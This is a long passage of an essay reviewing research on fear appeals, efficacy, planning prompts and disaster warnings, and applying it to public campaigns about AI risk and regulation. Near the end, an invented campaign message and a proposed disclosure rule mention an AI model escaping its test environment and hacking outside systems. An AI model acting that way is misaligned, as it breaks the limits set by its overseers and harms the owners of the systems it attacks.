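| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |

An efficacy statement assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it would work. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether fear appeals without one backfire, leaving people less willing to follow the advice than if they had not seen the message, or just help less. Fear appeals without an efficacy statement still worked, but they had about half the effect of those with one. The researchers found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

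That is good evidence against a general rule that one must never frighten people without offering a remedy. It is weaker evidence against Witte's model, because the model concerns what listeners believe, and Tannenbaum and colleagues could only record what the messages contained. Most people already know that they can use a condom or get vaccinated, so a frightening message about a disease can leave this out and still reach an audience that believes it can protect itself. Far fewer people are likely to have a remedy for dangerous AI in mind, so fear appeals about AI that offer no remedy might do worse than the average for health messages suggests.

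The averages also combine very different results. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, a fear appeal with an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.81 among 278 people, while one without had no effect among 277. In a smaller study by Ordoñana and colleagues, the message without an efficacy statement did slightly better. Studies that included efficacy statements may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as addressing problems that are easier to solve.

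Across the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss, but it gives campaigners no reason to make a frightening message more frightening. In 177 of the 248 samples, the researchers never asked people how afraid they felt, so some of the "highly frightening" messages may not have frightened anyone very much.

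Effects on behaviour are less certain than effects on opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people shown a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get vaccinated than people shown one without.

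### An early experiment with articles about AI

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested fear and hope in messages about AI. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it escaped human control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

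The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. It cut the share of people who rated existential risk extremely low on a seven-point scale to a third of the control group's share, and raised the share who rated it extremely high from 2% to 9%. It might have had a larger effect if readers had found it as credible as the other articles. In Witte's terms, some readers may have been managing their fear by doubting the message, though they may simply have noticed that it was one-sided.

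The fear article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in AI development. People who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Hopeful readers might see no need for a pause if they think researchers are already solving the problem.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. The hope article raised it most, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Hopeful feelings don't seem to explain its result, since fear, rather than hope, predicted support for regulation. Part of the explanation seems to be that its readers were more confident that regulation would work and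 found the article more credible.

The regulation result is the closest the AI research comes to supporting Witte's emphasis on efficacy, but the support is indirect. Roniger randomly assigned the articles, not the belief that regulation works, so people may have rated regulation as effective because they already liked it. With only about 300 people in each group, the experiment also had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two articles. That would be a large difference between two versions of a message, since the average effect of a fear appeal is only 0.29.

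Each condition also had only one article. Roniger wrote all three herself to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion. A clumsy paragraph in the fear article or a good example in the hope article could account for some of the results. To separate the effects of tone from those of wording, researchers would need several articles of each kind, preferably by different writers. Roniger also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

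The experiment still gives no sign that fear made people give up. People who read either the fear article or the hope article rated themselves more likely than the control group did to look for information about AI risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months. The effects were small, and the researcher could not check whether anyone followed through.

Roniger also mentions that Republicans perceived higher risks from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Making them more afraid might not increase their support. If they doubt that a federal agency would regulate AI well, they need a reason to trust that remedy, or perhaps a different remedy.

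### Why a vaccine is easier to recommend than a treaty

Vaccination suits fear appeals well. A person can get a vaccine in an afternoon and is better protected afterwards, whatever the government does. Doctors also know from trials how well the vaccine works. A frightened listener can therefore form an accurate belief about efficacy from a single sentence.

The remedies for an AI catastrophe are collective and political. Suppose a listener thinks that four things have to happen: enough people demand rules, politicians pass them, companies around the world obey them, and the rules prevent the catastrophe. If the listener gives each step a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole plan has about a 6% chance of working. That is the efficacy of everyone's efforts combined, and the listener still has to judge how much their own letter to a politician would add.

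No treaty on superintelligence has been tested, so nobody knows whether one would work. A campaigner who promised that it would might strengthen people's belief that something can be done, but the promise would be dishonest. An honest speaker can say that the rules would reduce the risk, explain why, and point to political campaigns that succeeded against long odds. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that people who warn about AI should speak in ways that build collective action rather than rule it out in advance. Research on fear appeals supports the advice to include a remedy, though it does not show that defeatist warnings about AI have reduced action.

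Hopeful messages do not reliably raise efficacy, the belief that something can be done. In the climate experiment by Hornsey and Fielding, good news about emissions made people feel less at risk but no more capable. In Witte's model, people consider a remedy only if they feel threatened, so such news can keep them from considering one at all. To raise efficacy, a hopeful message about AI would have to explain how public pressure contributes to progress on safety.

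A closely related belief, which political scientists call external political efficacy, is that the government responds to what citizens demand. Few people appear to hold it. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, found that only 18% of their American participants agreed even somewhat that the government responds when groups of citizens push for policy on issues like climate change. They also asked 500 young adults why they had never pushed for a change in policy, and the most common reason was that it would make no difference. They cite a survey in which 28% of registered voters said they would be willing to contact officials about global warming, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year.

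Page and colleagues tested two ways of raising political efficacy among about 6,000 Americans who believed that people cause climate change but did not know that the government had recently made progress on it. One was a video about the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate bill in American history, and how far it was expected to cut emissions. The video raised political efficacy by only 0.07 standard deviations and had no effect on what people did.

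Half of the people who watched that video then saw a five-minute cartoon. In it, a young woman called Annie loses her dog in a heatwave and is too angry and hopeless to think anything will change. An old man organising a climate march tells her how earlier movements won civil rights and votes for women. She recruits marchers, thousands turn up, a television interview spreads her story, and the government eventually passes a climate bill. The researchers wrote the script, and the cartoon cost about $11,000 to make.

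The cartoon raised political efficacy by a further 0.5 standard deviations. It increased donations to groups that lobby for climate policy by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about climate marches. The donations came from a bonus that each participant had a small chance of winning, so donating had a small but real expected cost. The effects were still strong one to four days later in a follow-up survey. The researchers presented it as an unrelated study, so participants who had only wanted to please them would have had no reason to keep answering the same way.

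But the cartoon had no detectable effect on emailing Congress, which is one of the main things AI campaigners ask of the public. It also worked on a sympathetic audience, since 59% of the participants were Democrats and 9% were Republicans, and most already wanted the government to do much more about the climate. We don't know how it would affect people who have not made up their minds about AI.

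The cartoon made people feel more hopeful and much more motivated, but also sadder and angrier, which complicates the choice between fear and hope. When the researchers controlled for either motivation or political efficacy, much of the cartoon's effect on action disappeared, which suggests that both contributed. A purely cheerful story might have left out the anger that gave Annie a reason to march.

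One of the researchers' questions would be easy to adapt to AI. They asked people to estimate the chance that a climate bill would pass if 2% of Americans contacted their representatives about it, and again if 10% did. The difference between the two answers shows how much a person thinks public pressure achieves. Pollsters regularly ask Americans how worried they are about AI, but asking this pair of questions about an AI safety bill would be more useful to campaigners deciding whether to address people's fear or their doubts about politics.

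Using a fictional success story also raises a question of honesty. Page and colleagues told viewers that the story was fiction, but it still implied that marches had helped to produce a law. AI campaigners could avoid this problem by using a true story, provided they can show that public pressure affected the outcome.

### Whether reminders of death make people reject the message

Trippenbach and colleagues found extinction the least compelling of six themes in a forced-choice test, and they give a psychological reason to avoid the subject. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, so most of the public will probably dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". If they are right, even including a good remedy in the message might not help, because people would stop listening before they reached it.

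The argument rests on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture's values and to their self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes' distraction, everyone rates an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will rate it more harshly. A well-known review of 277 experiments found a substantial average effect.

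Later attempts to reproduce such findings have often failed. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report five studies, none of which reproduced the basic effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Many Labs 4, a large multi-laboratory repeat of a classic terror management experiment, could not reproduce the finding under any conditions, according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*.

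Selective publication may explain why the older literature looks so much stronger. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. After corrections for unpublished failures and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, so the true effect could be zero or run in the opposite direction.

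Part of the theory has survived. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students in 22 laboratories write about death or dental pain. Some of the students then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin", while the others made words out of a set of letters. On the fragments, those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, about 0.17 more out of a possible six. The effect was strongest immediately after writing, which contradicts the theory's claim that people at first suppress thoughts of death. Rife and colleagues suggest that one can make people think about death without making them defend their worldview.

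*Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports that terror management researchers still argue that one prominent failed replication may have missed a real effect because of how the replication team ran the initial analysis. The studies by Treger and colleagues also had weaknesses, since they were not planned as replications and many participants were recruited online for small payments.

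One of those studies is unusually relevant to the AI debate because 47 of its 203 participants wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Another 55 wrote about their own death, and the rest wrote about dental pain or losing everyone close to them. Thinking about the end of humanity made no clear difference to how people judged the critical essay or how harshly they would treat a woman arrested for prostitution. In one of many further analyses, people who had imagined the end of humanity judged the essay more harshly than those who had imagined their own death, but with so many tests such a result can easily arise by chance.

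Even a successful replication would not prove what Trippenbach and colleagues need to show, because disliking a critical essay is different from rejecting a warning. Studies of fear appeals test this more directly. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 89 involved messages that used the word "death". They tested three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages should do better or worse, and found no support for any of them. When the outcome was measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first, though the two groups of studies also differed in other ways. But people exposed to these messages still moved towards the advice on average, which they would not have done if most had rejected it.

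The few direct tests on AI also go against the claim. Roniger's fear article raised the perceived risk of extinction more than her gentler ones did. After hearing an argument about human extinction at the Harvard event, many more people raised their estimates of the risk than lowered them. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates more also tended to become more confident in their answers. The audience had chosen to come, so it probably included few of the people most inclined to avoid the subject.

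Trippenbach and colleagues themselves mention a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and which they credit with influencing opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may explain why the film felt real, but not why so much death did not make viewers defensive. The film fits better with another of their arguments, that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. If that is the main obstacle, campaigners can talk about extinction, but they have to make it believable first.

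## Messages that name a concrete action

People can take a danger seriously and believe a remedy works, but still never get round to using it. In the best-known experiment on this problem, researchers tried to get students to walk to a campus health centre.

### The tetanus experiment

*Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) describes an experiment on persuading students to get tetanus shots. The researchers varied how frightening the message was and how specific the advice was. Some students received only general encouragement, with information about how well the shots worked and their availability on campus. Others also received a map showing the health centre and a list of times when shots were available. The researchers asked these students to look over their weekly schedules and choose a time to go.

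These students were seniors at Yale. According to *Beyond good intentions*, a review of research on planning (Rogers, Milkman and colleagues, 2015), 28% of those who received the plan got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received only the encouragement.

The more frightening message made students more favourable to the shots and strengthened their intention to get one, but it did not get more of them to the health centre. A researcher who measured only intentions would have concluded that fear worked. Leventhal and colleagues also found that students had to feel some alarm before they would act at all, so a map alone would probably have achieved little.

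The experiment can't show which part of the plan made the difference. Seniors had lived on or near the campus for years, and most presumably knew where the health centre was, so the map may have helped more by getting them to picture the trip than by informing them.

Later trials tested similar prompts on other groups, some very large, and most found smaller gains. In the table, the Dutch figures come from Brewer et al., a review of the psychology of vaccination. The flu figures come from *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011), and the rest come from Rogers and colleagues.

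| Action | Without a planning prompt | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Tetanus shot, Yale seniors | 3% | 28% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination, Dutch men who have sex with men | 9% | 21% |
| Flu shot, employees of an American company | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| Voting in Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| Colonoscopy, American employees overdue for one | 6.2% | 7.2% |

In the flu trial, every employee received a letter giving the date, time and place of a free clinic at work. Some letters also had a box for writing down the date and time the employee planned to go. Because both groups had the practical details, the gain of 4.2 points comes from the planning alone. In the tetanus experiment, only one group had the list of times, so part of the much larger gain may have come from the information itself. In the flu trial, a box for the date alone raised vaccination by just 1.5 points, which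 could be chance. When the clinic was open for a single day, the full prompt added 8 points.

Planning prompts do nothing for people who don't intend to act, and even asking people about their intentions can make them more or less likely to act. Brewer et al. describe a trial in which 42% of health workers who received a survey about flu shots got vaccinated, compared with 36% of those who didn't receive it. But other research suggests that such questions strengthen whatever intention a person already has, so they could make opponents less likely to act. An AI campaign should therefore try planning questions on its own subscribers before using them with strangers.

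Prompts also add little when the task is easy. If a link opens a letter already addressed to the reader's representative, the reader has almost nothing to plan, so the campaign does better to ask them to send the letter now.

### What disaster warnings contain

A flood warning has to get people out of their homes within hours, so disaster researchers have thought hard about what it should contain. They generally want it to give the hazard, the place, the time, the action to take and the source. The table shows an invented flood warning and suggests equivalents for a message about AI.

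| Part | Flood warning | Message about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Water up to two metres deep | AI agents that break into other organisations' computers |
| Place | Every house east of Mill Road | The companies that build such agents, and the legislature that could regulate them |
| Time | By 6 p.m. today | The date of the next vote |
| Action | Leave by 4 p.m. and go to the high school | Call a named legislator and ask for a particular vote |
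| Source | The county fire chief | A named person with a known job and known interests |

A warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade identifies the hazard and roughly when it might happen, but listeners need to know when they have to act. That date is usually much sooner and much easier to predict.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people respond to a warning. They first have to receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. Tornado warnings on an English-language radio station, for example, missed residents of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations. People then form views of the threat, the actions open to them, and the others involved, such as officials and neighbours. They decide what to do based on these views, but may be unable to do it if, for example, they have no car.

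Anyone who is unsure at one of these stages tends to look for more information before moving on, which researchers call "milling". They phone a relative, turn on the television or look out of the window to see whether the neighbours are packing. The more a warning leaves out, the longer people mill, and some do so until it is too late to leave. Lindell and Perry make an exception: sources with extreme credibility or the power to compel people may get immediate obedience without explaining anything. They add that panic is rare in disasters, and that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they think poorly.

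Milling, the search for confirmation before acting on a warning, is probably a bigger problem for warnings about AI than for warnings about floods. A family that doubts a flood warning can look at the river, but someone who doubts a warning about AI will look it up and find scientists who disagree with each other and a president who calls the danger a hoax. A message can shorten the search by giving readers something they can check themselves, such as a company's own report of an incident.

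In *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (2012), Wood, Mileti and colleagues argue that communicators should talk less about a risk and more about what to do about it. They interviewed adults in 3,300 American households in 2007 and 2008 and analysed about 2,800 of the interviews. They asked whether people had made an emergency plan, stockpiled supplies, bought safety equipment or copied important documents, and whether they knew anyone else who had.

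Knowing others who had prepared was the best predictor of preparing. Other things being equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on their own preparations, compared with 0.17 for having received specific information about what to do and 0.09 for milling. Wood and colleagues conclude that people copy what they see, partly because it convinces them that the preparations work, though this belief accounts for little of the link. Each standard deviation of knowing others who had prepared was linked to a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in the belief, and each standard deviation of the belief was linked to a rise of 0.18 in preparing, so the indirect effect was only 0.03 (0.18 × 0.18).

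This was a survey, so it doesn't show that seeing others prepare causes people to prepare themselves. Cautious people may choose cautious friends, or persuade their friends to prepare. The analysis also had no measure of how worried people were or how much they had heard about the danger, so it could not test the main recommendation, which is to communicate actions rather than risk.

*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports telephone surveys of a community near petrochemical plants, covering 400 residents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. What residents thought of sheltering indoors and what they believed others expected predicted whether they intended to do it after a chemical release, but how threatened they felt did not. That supports the advice to talk about actions. However, people who live near a chemical plant have probably heard about the danger already,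 while most of the public has heard much less about the dangers of AI.

### Planning and imagining in a climate experiment

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 short texts and exercises on 7,624 American adults. Participants then rated whether they intended to do each of twelve actions more or less often. Seven were individual, such as eating vegan meals, and five were collective, such as donating or volunteering.

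Six of the 17 raised these intentions. They are listed here from the largest effect to the smallest:

1. Imagining oneself in a bad future that climate action could have prevented
2. Writing a letter to a child one knows, to be read in 2050
3. Planning an individual action, including obstacles and how to overcome them
4. Listing personal benefits of climate-friendly actions over the next six months
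5. Imagining a fictional character in the same bad future
6. Planning a collective action, such as contacting a representative

Sinclair and colleagues describe the effects of their leading interventions as small to medium. In another exercise, participants wrote about why climate headlines mattered to people they knew. This raised willingness to share news by 16%, but it was not among the six interventions that raised intentions to act.

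The planning exercises worked, but the collective one had the smallest effect of the six, and most AI campaigns want collective action. In the interventions that failed, participants read how much various actions would cut emissions, or learned how to shrink their own carbon footprint. They came away with a stronger belief in the actions' impact but were no more inclined to take them. These texts named specific actions and explained what they would achieve, much as a leaflet asking people to call their representative would. In the successful exercises, participants had to picture a future or write out a plan themselves.

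The team measured intentions, not behaviour. People who have just spent several minutes planning to drive less may feel obliged to say they will. The control group completed no exercise, so its members didn't face that pressure. Participants had also said beforehand that they believed in climate change, and liberals outnumbered conservatives. The 63-country study described earlier did measure effort, and none of the interventions it tested clearly increased it.

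### A shot protects one person, a call protects nobody in particular

The most famous evidence for naming a concrete action comes from encouraging Yale students to get tetanus shots. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so the students who got the shot received its whole benefit, whatever their classmates did. A call to a legislator about AI, like the letter discussed earlier, instead mostly benefits other people.

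Vaccines against contagious diseases are a closer comparison, because they also protect other people. Brewer et al. found no study that had convincingly raised vaccination rates by appealing to concern for others. One campaign told health workers that a flu shot would protect their patients and families, and uptake did not change. Brewer et al. also report that people's perceived risk of catching flu predicted whether they got vaccinated about three times as strongly as their perceived risk of infecting others.

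Incentives can change whether people act to protect others. In one laboratory game, vaccination worked best for the group when "young" players got vaccinated to protect "old" ones. Young players did so when researchers paid them according to the group's total points, but not when their pay depended on their own points. Campaigners can't pay citizens according to how well humanity does, but they can choose to talk about a danger that affects people the listener cares about.

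The voting trial is more encouraging, because a vote, like a call to a legislator, is only one among many. Rogers and David Nickerson randomly assigned 287,000 people to get no call, an ordinary call encouraging them to vote, or a call with planning questions about when they would vote, where they would be coming from and how they would get to the polling place. The ordinary call raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points and the call with the questions by 4.1. The questions seem to have helped most in households with only one eligible voter, perhaps because people who live with other voters had already talked about when to go.

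So a plan can help people take an action whose benefits everyone shares. But an election has advantages that an AI bill lacks. People already know the date, officials assign each voter a polling place, and many consider voting a duty. A campaign that wants people to call about a bill has to supply the date and phone number itself, and probably some of the sense of duty.

A message can also report how many people have already acted. In a hypothetical scenario that varied how many others had been vaccinated, some people were tempted to rely on everyone else's protection, but the desire to do what most others were doing had a larger effect. That fits the survey of household preparations. The number has to be true, and a campaign with only a few callers should probably leave it out.

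### Who could act

A message that names an action has to be written for someone who can take it.

| Who | What a message could ask | Natural deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Call their own representative about a particular bill | The day before the vote |
| Employees of AI companies | Sign a joint letter asking management to admit outside evaluators | Before the next model release |
| Legislators | Co-sponsor a bill or propose an amendment | The end of the session |
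| Companies | Let a named evaluator inspect a model, and publish the findings | Before the model's release |

AI company employees are far fewer than voters, but each has more influence and more to lose. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he urged his fellow researchers to "call for different conditions". He made clear whom he was addressing, but he didn't say which conditions to demand or from whom, so researchers who agreed would still have had to draft a demand before anyone could sign it.

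Naming an action can also shift attention to the wrong people. Environmental agencies and charities widely promote carbon footprint calculators, which the oil company British Petroleum developed. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such tools make people think about their own habits instead of energy policy. An AI company could similarly urge users to double-check what a chatbot tells them. That advice is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide what to build.

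### Comparing real requests

In September 2026, as world leaders met at the United Nations, the Future of Life Institute's president demanded that every country license AI companies, hold companies and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). According to the same page, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face called for better incident disclosure when they briefed the Security Council that week. The table compares these requests with others.

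| Request | Who has to act | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately, for at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not specified | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
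| Aguirre's demands, September 2026 | Every country | License, impose liability, halt and exclude | Immediately |
| Outside audits, from Amodei's September essay | Leading AI companies | Give evaluators the access that employees have | Anthropic committed at once |
| Better incident disclosure, September 2026 | Not specified in the summary | Disclose more about incidents | No date given |
| Contacting a representative | One voter | Ask for a particular vote | Before the vote |

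The pause letter clearly stated who should act, what they should do and when, but no leading laboratory paused. The students in the tetanus experiment had no reason to avoid the health centre, while the laboratories were competing with each other and nobody could make them stop. A precise request helps people who are willing to act but haven't got round to it. If they are unwilling, a campaign has to work out who could put pressure on them or pass a law.

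The 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute also organised, includes a condition for ending the ban, which makes it easier to support for people who want superintelligence eventually. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree. Experts are so divided that the condition might not be met for decades, which some signatories would consider a good outcome.

Some of Aguirre's four demands depend more than others on countries acting together. Any large country could make companies liable for harm, or close its market to unsafe ones, without waiting for anyone else. A halt to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, accomplishes much less if one country does it alone. The licensing demand would require companies to guarantee, before they develop a system, that it will be controllable and safe, which amounts to a ban if nobody can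 honestly give that guarantee.

Audits are a good thing to ask for because outsiders can easily check whether a company has let evaluators in. Incident disclosure is the vaguest item in the table, but it would be easy to make specific. For example, a law could require a company to tell a named agency within three days if a model gets out of a test environment or attacks an outside system.

All these requests except the one in the last row call for action by governments and companies. An ordinary reader who agrees with them can at most add a signature. Readers also need to know what they can do about a list of policies, though campaigners often treat the list itself as a call to action.

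### Support for specific measures

Most Americans support strict measures on AI when a pollster describes them. In a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it is safe, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

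Respondents could support several approaches at once. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both, although the two are incompatible. Agreeing to a proposal in a survey commits people to nothing, and these respondents had just read about the risks.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so that they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

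People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, or roughly 56% to 44%. That lead is much smaller than the polls suggest. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as strong. Support for safety did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right. In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance.

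Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and respondents in the other five countries favored international ones. Campaigners for a treaty between the two leading AI powers will therefore find the least support for international rules in those two countries. But the experiment tested broad priorities, so it can't show how people would respond to a particular treaty.

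People in Engagious' focus groups backed specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign may be able to ask for a reporting law without first persuading anyone that AI could end humanity.

It is much less certain that these messages lead people to contact their representatives. The climate cartoon that raised donations and interest in marches had no detectable effect on emails to Congress. ControlAI, the British group that pays YouTube creators, directs people to an online form for writing to their representatives. It also briefs politicians, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support is a better measure of success than video views because a politician who signs takes a public position. However, we can't tell from the total how much of that support came from constituents'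 letters and how much from the briefings, and some of these politicians may have wanted such rules anyway. A year later the government still wanted international principles before a British law.

ControlAI or a similar group could measure the effect of letters by using the design of the voting trial. It could randomly choose half of the constituencies where it has supporters, ask the supporters there to write, and compare how many politicians in each half sign up over the next three months. It could also test the wording of its request by asking some supporters to write and others to say when they will write.

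### Objections to asking for something specific

A specific request can split a coalition. Company heads and their critics both signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 because they had to agree to so little. Adding a call for a ban on superintelligence would have driven away the company heads, and adding a call for voluntary audits would have driven away some of the critics.

How much support a campaign loses depends on what it asks for. In the Bryson Gillette survey, support was about ten percentage points lower for an immediate pause than for heavy regulation, and only 30% wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a coalition can make quite specific demands without losing most of its supporters. Vague demands also have a drawback. When the call to "slow down" spread in September 2026, everyone from company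 heads to congressional leaders could repeat it without agreeing on what anyone should do. Groups that disagree about a ban can still campaign together for a reporting law and pursue their other aims separately.

Another objection is that the requested action may be wrong, since nobody has tested AI rules the way doctors test vaccines. If Dario Amodei was right that 2023 was too early for a slowdown, a six-month pause that year would have used up public patience for little benefit.

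Vague warnings don't avoid this problem, because if campaigners don't choose a measure, officials and companies eventually will. A campaigner can limit the damage by preferring measures that are useful under many forecasts and easy to reverse, such as incident reports, or by attaching an expiry date. But the measures that are easiest to reverse may also be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, so people who expect one soon may reasonably prefer to risk asking for too much.

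Scientists also worry that a specific request will make them look partisan. The experiments on climate scientists described earlier found little loss of credibility on average, with the clearest losses for unpopular measures. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is also reassuring, since putting safety first appealed to people on both the left and the right. Endorsing a bill is riskier than endorsing a measure, though, because a bill's sponsors belong to political parties. A scientist who wants to avoid taking sides can explain what a reporting rule would reveal and what it would miss, and let a campaign group ask legislators to vote for it.

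### A vague warning rewritten

An ordinary warning might read, "AI is becoming dangerously powerful, and the world must act before it is too late." Readers can't tell whether "the world" includes them or what acting would involve. The following version is for voters in one American state. The bill, the people and the number of callers are invented.

*In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. On Wednesday, March 10, a committee of our state senate will vote on a bill that would make AI companies report such incidents to the attorney general within three days. Our senator, Dana Ruiz, is on the committee and has not decided how to vote. Please call her office by Friday, March 5, and ask her to vote yes. The call takes about three minutes, and 140 people in our district have already made it. What time will you call? Reply and let me know.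 I teach computer science at the state university and own no shares in AI companies. Maria Chen*

This version covers all five parts of a disaster warning. It opens with an event readers can look up, which should shorten their search for confirmation. The number of earlier callers shows that others are acting, and the question about time is the same kind of prompt that helped in the voting trial. Rogers and colleagues report that plans work better when people tell someone else about them, which is why Chen asks for a reply. Her last sentence addresses her expertise and motives.

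The request is far smaller than the original warning seemed to call for. A reporting law would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a campaigner who expects extinction within ten years may find it absurd to ask for so little. The same format would work for a vote on a ban, if a legislature scheduled one. Without a vote, the campaigner has to create an occasion, for example by inviting Senator Ruiz to a public meeting on a fixed date and asking people to come.

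## Which danger to name, and with what evidence

Maria Chen's invented message cites a hacking incident, asks for a reporting law and never mentions extinction. Suppose Chen privately believes that AI will probably kill everyone. Some campaigners would accuse her of hiding the most important thing she knows. Others would praise her for starting with something her readers can picture. A third group would be glad she left extinction out, because they think talk of it draws attention away from present harms. Present harms are damage that AI is already doing, or that people widely think it is doing, for example to jobs, children or privacy.

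### Candour or a gentler start

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, is the best-known advocate of stating the danger plainly. MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and not to waste its credibility on sounding strange. It gave three reasons for ignoring them. First, many other organisations were already seeking compromises, and their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. Second, audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Third, only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade anyone to take a step as drastic as a worldwide halt.

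The last reason is the strongest, but it applies only to people who want something drastic. A campaigner can't justify a worldwide halt by pointing to job losses, because most listeners would expect a smaller remedy. Asking companies to report incidents is a modest enough request to avoid this problem. People who disagree about what to say may therefore do so because they want different policies.

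MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who seem ashamed of their fears teach others to dismiss those fears. He describes a dinner where he urged the guests to speak freely to an elected official. The boldest of them said only that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

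Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose and mistook it for an attempt to protect big companies from competition. He argues that asking for annual reports looked "fishy" if the drafters thought everyone's life was at stake. He admits that he and the drafter each read the outcome as support for what they already believed, so it can't settle their disagreement.

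His other evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that some experienced people will listen to the blunt version, but not that a milder book would have done worse. People who agree to read a book on human extinction are also not typical of the public. A commenter on the forum version of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* thought that not seeming ashamed was mostly a matter of personal confidence. If so, a confident speaker might do equally well with a gentler message.

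Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children. Besides their arguments about reminders of death and unfamiliar dangers, they point out that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They still want to prevent a catastrophe, and they expect laws prompted by everyday harms, such as a requirement for independent audits, to make one less likely. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* also recommends focusing on working people's economic interests, but as a way to build political power against the AI industry.

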